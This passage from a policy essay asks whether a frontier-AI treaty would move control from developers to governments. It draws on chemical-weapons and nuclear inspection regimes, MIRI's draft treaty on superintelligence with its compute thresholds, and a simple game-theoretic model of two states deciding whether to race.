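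The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators in 1997 that its members didn't make chemical weapons and had a duty to keep their products from being turned into weapons. American companies already faced strict export controls, and the treaty would hold foreign companies to similar standards. This has partly happened. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that inspectors made their 500th industry inspection in China in 2024.

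Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. In a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that American companies could lose "hundreds of millions" of dollars in overseas sales if the United States didn't join. Those sales were probably about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, so the commercial motive was real but fairly small.

Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, thought it would burden 3,000 to 8,000 businesses, many of them small, and expose them to industrial espionage. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that big companies cope well with regulation, which keeps smaller competitors out. Critics of Dario Amodei's plan for AI legislation now make much the same argument.

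The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 plant sites to file declarations, over 90 per cent of them on a very simple form, and about 40 to face a routine inspection each year. In 2025 it estimated that the forms covered about 725 businesses, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance*. Helms's estimate looks much too high, although a business can own several sites and the industry has changed since 1997.

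### A poisoned doorknob in Pennsylvania

The 1998 Act also made it a federal crime for anyone to make, possess or use a chemical weapon. It defined the term so broadly that prosecutors used the Act against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist whose husband had got another woman pregnant. Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, car door handles and front doorknob, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014). The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water.

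Bond pleaded guilty but challenged the law. The Supreme Court ruled for her unanimously in June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Act did not cover her crime. The Court found no clear sign that Congress had meant it to cover a "purely local" assault of the kind states normally prosecute, according to ASIL, a society of international lawyers.

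The Supreme Court held in Missouri v. Holland (1920) that Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty, even in an area it could not otherwise regulate. The New York Times reported that Roberts interpreted the Act narrowly and so did not have to rule on how far that power goes. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have limited that power.

Bond therefore gives Congress a reason to write implementing laws clearly, especially when they affect matters usually left to the states, but it didn't weaken the rules for chemical plants. A law about companies that sell nationwide would also be easier to defend in court, because Congress can regulate interstate commerce without a treaty.

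### Nuclear firms and their licences

Nuclear companies had much less independence to lose. American companies have needed a federal licence to run a reactor since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed them to own one. Japan, West Germany and Britain passed licensing laws later in the 1950s.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. They also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. For these checks, known as safeguards, a plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium arrives, leaves and stays, and the state reports the figures. Inspectors compare these figures with the actual stock and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. The IAEA watches for losses as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough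 for a bomb.

Governments could enforce these duties through the licences they already issued, so they gained little new power over reactor operators. The larger change was that foreign inspectors could now check what a government said about its own industry.

Companies in West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would expose them to espionage and put them at a disadvantage against American companies, which faced none. To reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian plants to inspection too, and an agreement took effect in 1980. It was much less demanding than the West German and Japanese agreements, because the United States can exclude sites for national security reasons and the IAEA inspects only a few of the rest.

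### After Iraq

Iraq had joined the nuclear treaty, but routine inspections covered only the nuclear material it declared, including material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. Those that sign must also report on uranium mines, certain research, and factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, even if those factories never handle nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, sometimes at two hours' notice, and can take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have a protocol in force.

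Many of the affected firms had no nuclear licence, so governments needed new powers to get information from them. Britain passed a law for this in 2000 and the United States in 2006. The American protocol took effect in 2009, again with an exception for national security.

The protocol is weakest on private research. If a company studies enrichment without using nuclear material, and without government money or authorisation, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to tell the IAEA about it.

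### Export controls without a treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, coordinates export controls without a binding treaty or inspectors. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member controls exports under its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Members share information about some sales and refusals, but one may approve a sale that another has refused.

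In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain tools for breaking into computers. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to do this in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that it would restrict the tools they used to find and report software flaws. Commerce dropped the draft, the members narrowed the control in 2017, and Commerce issued a rule in 2021. The eight-year delay might have put the United States in breach of a binding treaty, but the arrangement is not binding, so the delay had no legal consequences and the firms got a better rule.

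Any member can also block a new entry, because additions require consensus. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies have agreed some controls on chips and quantum technology outside the arrangement.

| | Did the state gain power over firms? | Did the state lose freedom? | Did outsiders see inside firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, it can demand reports and access | Yes, but the US president can refuse inspections | Yes, but most plants rarely get a visit |
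| Nuclear safeguards | Little, because operators already had licences | A lot for states without nuclear weapons, little for the United States | Yes, wherever inspectors check nuclear material |
| Additional Protocol | Some, over suppliers and researchers without licences | Yes, inspectors can ask to see more places | Yes, at more kinds of firm |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No, the power comes from national law | Very little, since members still decide on licences | No, only governments share information |

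### How far the comparison carries

Governments gained the most power over firms that had no licence before the treaty. A frontier developer needs no licence to train a model, so in that respect it is more like Larkfield than like a reactor owner.

Chemical and nuclear inspectors, however, have the advantage of checking things that can be weighed or counted. A stocktake can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the developer still has the original. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but to find out what the chips were doing they would need to examine the developer's records and software. These are largely research data, which the 1998 Act usually keeps from inspectors.

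AI developers also change their products faster than chemical plants do. An occasional visit to a chemical plant still has some value because the plant may make the same product for decades, but a developer can train several generations of models in the time between two OPCW visits to an ordinary plant.

The chemical industry's support is also an imperfect guide to how AI companies would behave. The convention banned weapons that Webber's members didn't sell, and let them keep making almost all of their products. A treaty that limited the most capable models would restrict the main product of the companies it covered.

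## Whether a treaty would shift control or only formalise it

Congress gave officials access to private chemical plants because the United States had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it could have passed much the same law without a treaty. People who think a treaty on frontier AI would only formalise existing power can argue that Congress could likewise give officials access to AI developers without one.

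### The formalising argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. States can already make frontier developers comply.
2. A treaty binds states, and it reaches companies only through national law.
3. So a treaty gives a state no power over companies that the state could not take alone.
4. So a treaty does not shift control from companies to states.

Some states can already make developers comply on some decisions, such as public releases in the United States and China. But no American official has clear power to stop a domestic training run, and most governments have no frontier developer to give orders to.

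A defender of the premise might reply that a state "can" do anything its legislature could authorise. In that sense the US government can already control training, because Congress could pass a licensing law next month. This reading makes the premise true but creates a problem later in the argument.

Treaties generally reach companies only through national law, though American courts apply some treaties directly. An airline passenger, for instance, can sue under the Montreal Convention of 1999 without any further statute. But lawyers generally agree that a treaty can't create crimes by itself, and a limit on training would be easy to ignore if it carried no penalties. So a treaty on frontier AI would almost certainly need an implementing law.

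If so, a treaty gives the US government no power over American companies that Congress couldn't have created alone. It could, however, give the government power over foreign companies that Congress can't. For example, only China can let American inspectors into a data centre in Hangzhou, and it would presumably want something in return.

The argument fails most clearly at its last step. It shows that a treaty isn't necessary for control to shift to the state, but not that control wouldn't shift under one. Suppose Halyard, the invented developer, begins a long training run on Monday, when no law lets officials stop it. On Friday, Congress passes such a law to carry out a treaty. Before the law passes, Halyard decides whether the run continues, and afterwards an official can decide. Congress could have passed the law years earlier without a treaty, but control still moved on Friday.

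A better argument that a treaty would only formalise control is based on the votes it needs. A treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, more than an ordinary statute does. If that many senators were ready to limit training, Congress would probably be ready to pass a law anyway, so the treaty would cause little of the resulting control. This holds unless a promise from other countries changes what legislators and officials are willing to do.

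### What a promise to other states adds

A treaty obliges governments to impose controls that would otherwise be optional. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days and could have lifted them after two. If a treaty had required the restriction, lifting it early would have been a breach, and other governments could have complained or stopped keeping their own promises. Under international law, a government can't use a gap in its national law as an excuse for a breach, so one that signs without the necessary powers has to get them.

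Congress has written treaty commitments into domestic law before. It passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998, and it amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol.

A treaty can also outlast the government that signed it, though not always. President Trump was able to end Biden's reporting scheme on his first day back in office because it depended on a presidential order. But presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate, as Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Agreements that never went to the Senate are even less durable. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on presidential authority alone, and Trump has left it twice.

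Most of the durability of a treaty's controls would come from the implementing law, which stays in force until Congress repeals it, even if the president withdraws from the treaty. The treaty adds a reason to keep the law, because a country that withdraws also frees its rivals from their promises.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that shows how far control could shift. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every kind of thinking) would wipe out humanity. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but they accept that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

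The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses:

- **Above 10²⁴**: each state bans the run. This limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's reporting law. All the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could reach it in under half an hour.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**: the state reports the run in advance, including all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve it in writing.
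- **Below 10²²**: the developer needs no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform that many operations.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the state has declared to an international technical body. That body could pause an approved run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

Under the draft, companies could keep owning their data centres and chips. A developer would keep its shareholders, buildings and existing models, but would no longer decide what to train next. This would transfer much more control than a government would get from a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI.

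Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would gradually make any limit on computing power useless. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in four years would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations today.

### Two states and a power that neither uses

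A state may have power over its developers but decline to use it for fear that a rival will get ahead. Suppose two countries, Averland and Bressia, each have one frontier developer and a law that lets a minister stop any training run. Both states can therefore already make their developers comply. Each minister can restrain the local developer or let it race. The table gives the value of each outcome to each country, with Averland's value first. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for now.

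| | Bressia restrains | Bressia races |
|---|---|---|
| **Averland restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Averland races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Bressia restrains its developer, Averland gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If Bressia races, Averland gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better for Averland either way, and the same is true for Bressia. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained their developers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

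A treaty that consists only of promises doesn't help, because each minister still gains by breaking them. A treaty could add inspectors and a 3-point penalty for any country they catch cheating, perhaps the loss of its chip imports. If they catch half of all cheats, secretly racing against a country that keeps its word is worth 4 minus 1.5 on average, or 2.5. Keeping the treaty is worth 3, so cheating is no longer the better choice. If they catch only one cheat in five, cheating is worth 3.4 and the treaty fails. With these numbers, inspectors have to catch more than a third of cheats for the treaty to work.

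Scher and colleagues would reject the payoff of 4 for racing alone, because they think superintelligence built by anyone would endanger everyone, including the winner. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5. Each country then prefers to restrain if it expects the other to, but a country that restrains alone still gets only 1. Averland should therefore restrain only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Bressia will. Inspections can help even without a penalty, by making each side more confident that the other will restrain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how to check a ban like MIRI's, likewise assumes that countries won't trust each other to enforce an agreement themselves.

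There is some evidence that rivalry matters less for short restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which is close to the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured. Commerce held back Fable for 18 days, less than a tenth of that gap. A ban on large training runs lasting several years would erase the American lead, so the United States seems much less likely to adopt one alone.

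A joint halt by the United States and China may not be enough either. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Strictly, a treaty would not shift control from companies to states, because both ministers can already stop a training run without one. But while neither dares to, the developers decide what to train. A treaty that works would change that, so someone who cares about what companies actually do has little reason to call it a formality.

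### What governments would give up

A treaty may take power from governments as well as from companies. A state that promises to ban large training runs usually promises not to conduct any itself. The ban in the MIRI draft applies equally to defence ministries and to OpenAI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that the central prohibition follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has always been mainly about what governments may have. The treaty proposed in *New AI safety treaty paper out* would ideally cover public- and private-sector models, whether for civilian or military use.

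Under the draft, the American government would also no longer be able to approve every domestic training run on its own. A Chinese inspector could refuse a medium-sized run in Texas even if the White House, Congress and the developer all wanted it, and an American inspector could do the same in Hangzhou. The two governments would initially be the only members of the treaty's executive council, where each would have a veto.

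Other governments would give up more control than the United States and China, and get less in return. Mistral would need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model in France, but the French government wouldn't have a similar say over training runs in the United States. France might still accept this if it thought the alternative was extinction. Scher and colleagues say the council could grow, and they expect sanctions or access to AI infrastructure to persuade reluctant countries.

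A treaty about military use could strengthen a developer against its own government. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly over the company's restriction on autonomous weapons. If a treaty and an American law had banned such weapons, the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" would not have covered them, and Anthropic would not have had to defend that restriction.

No such ban exists, but governments have moved slightly in that direction. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement limits armed forces but places no obligations on developers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed in Barbados for a general framework on AI risk, and the next day he repeated a call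 for talks on a binding treaty about lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*).

### Four clauses

How much a treaty would add to states' existing control depends on the clause. The table lists four clauses that a moderate treaty might contain and shows whether each government could impose them on developers today without a new law.

| Clause | United States | China | European Union | What a treaty adds |
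|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | No clear power: nobody has tested the Defense Production Act for this | Probably, by informal order: there is no published rule | No: the Commission gets notice of large runs but can't halt them | A duty to create and use the power, and some assurance about rivals |
| Testing before release | By request only, for up to 30 days | Yes for public chatbots, though the tests mostly concern content | Yes for models with systemic risk, though developers run their own tests | Shared tests, with results that governments can compare |
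| Incident notice | In part: California requires it, and New York and Illinois will from January, but no federal law does | Yes for serious cybersecurity incidents | Yes for models with systemic risk | Warnings to other governments |
| Site inspection | No general power to enter a data centre and examine a training run | Yes for companies that offer a public service | In part: officials can demand access to a model, but have no clear right to enter the building | Entry for foreign inspectors |

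A limit on training would shift the most control in the United States and the EU, where it would give officials a power they lack. In China it would mostly formalise what officials could probably do already. Beijing might still find it the hardest clause to accept, since it would limit the government's own projects and its freedom to let Chinese developers catch up.

The testing clause would add the least to state power in the EU and China. In the United States, it would require testing that the government now only requests.

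Notification of AI incidents is already partly international. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree*, Associated Press, 2026). The summit did not produce a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

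The US government can't use the channel to warn China about an incident it hasn't heard of, and no federal law requires developers to report incidents. If warnings became a binding duty, Congress would have a strong reason to pass such a law, which would give the government a new power over companies.

Site inspection is the clause that a state is least able to achieve alone. Congress could let American officials, and even Chinese inspectors, into American data centres, but it would need China's agreement to get American inspectors into Chinese data centres in return. Foreign inspectors would also be a new kind of risk for a developer, because its code and training data are very valuable to competitors. The MIRI draft would let inspectors look at both on site but forbid them to take away any data or storage devices, though they could still remember ideas they had seen.

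Inspectors would also need to know where the data centres are. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000 H100s, but aren't sure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of under 100 to be quite difficult to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make checking much harder. A treaty that relies on counting chips may therefore work better if countries sign it soon.

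### Supporters and critics

The treaty proposals differ mainly in how much they would stop. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban AI systems that need more than a set amount of computing power. MIRI's proposal would add limits on research and much closer monitoring. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for something milder. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when models pass certain levels of capability.

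Neither the United States nor China signed the September call, and the countries that did, such as Norway, Kenya and Singapore, aren't home to any of the leading developers. This makes sense, because the argument that a treaty would only formalise existing control is weakest for the countries that signed. A treaty could give Norway its first real say over what OpenAI or DeepSeek trains, while the United States would have to share the good deal of control it already has over American developers.

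*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to oppose a limit on training, since it sells the chips used for it.

Scher and colleagues concede part of the argument that a treaty would only formalise existing control. They expect governments to enforce their treaty with both existing and new powers, and point out that the United States already controls exports, inspects nuclear sites and restricts some nuclear research. But nearly all the powers over training would be new.

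Some critics fear that governments would misuse these powers. In a 2023 essay, the programmer Jeremy Howard argued that strict AI licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and might not make anyone safer. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse a system that gathers chips into a few places, monitors training and tracks researchers.

They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest limiting the risk of government abuse through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

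How convincing the case for a treaty is depends on how soon one expects superintelligence. Someone who thinks it is close may reasonably prefer inspectors to ten unaccountable executives. Someone who thinks it is distant will compare the treaty with the present, in which several companies compete and their researchers can mostly work on what they like. MIRI's safeguards also depend on the governments applying them. A treaty's list of people to monitor would give China little new information, since it already requires some leading AI researchers to get permission to travel, but it would add a lot to what American officials know and could misuse.

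A treaty could also make government power less arbitrary than it was in 2026, when the Commerce Department acted against Fable by private letter and the White House never published its testing framework. An implementing law could require published thresholds, a deadline and review by a judge. But a treaty wouldn't guarantee these limits, and a hurried law could give officials the powers without them. For people who fear concentrated state power, the implementing law therefore matters at least as much as the treaty.

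### Paris and Bridgetown

The two most prominent international steps of November 2026 are both non-binding. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies. Bessent took part for the United States, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

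Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, so on paper their promises don't depend on national law. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate". They also committed to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

The shutdown commitment covers the two areas where governments have the least power, but it gives states no control because the developer keeps the switch and decides when to use it. It may still help a state later if its legislature passes a law like the AI Kill Switch Act, because companies that had kept the commitment would find it cheaper to comply and harder to argue that compliance was impossible.

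In the declaration, governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm. All parties agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to publish the non-sensitive results. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. By 10 November, it had given British ministers no new powers to inspect models.

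Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. He made the request at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that companies building AI systems must be held to account, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are.

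A UN secretary-general can't bind any state or company, and in his appeal Guterres also left open whether the framework would be a treaty. A year would be very fast for a treaty with inspectors, since diplomats spent about 12 years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which then took more than four years to come into force. A year is more realistic for common tests or a form for reporting incidents, which countries could adopt without waiting for the United States and China to settle who may inspect whose data centres.
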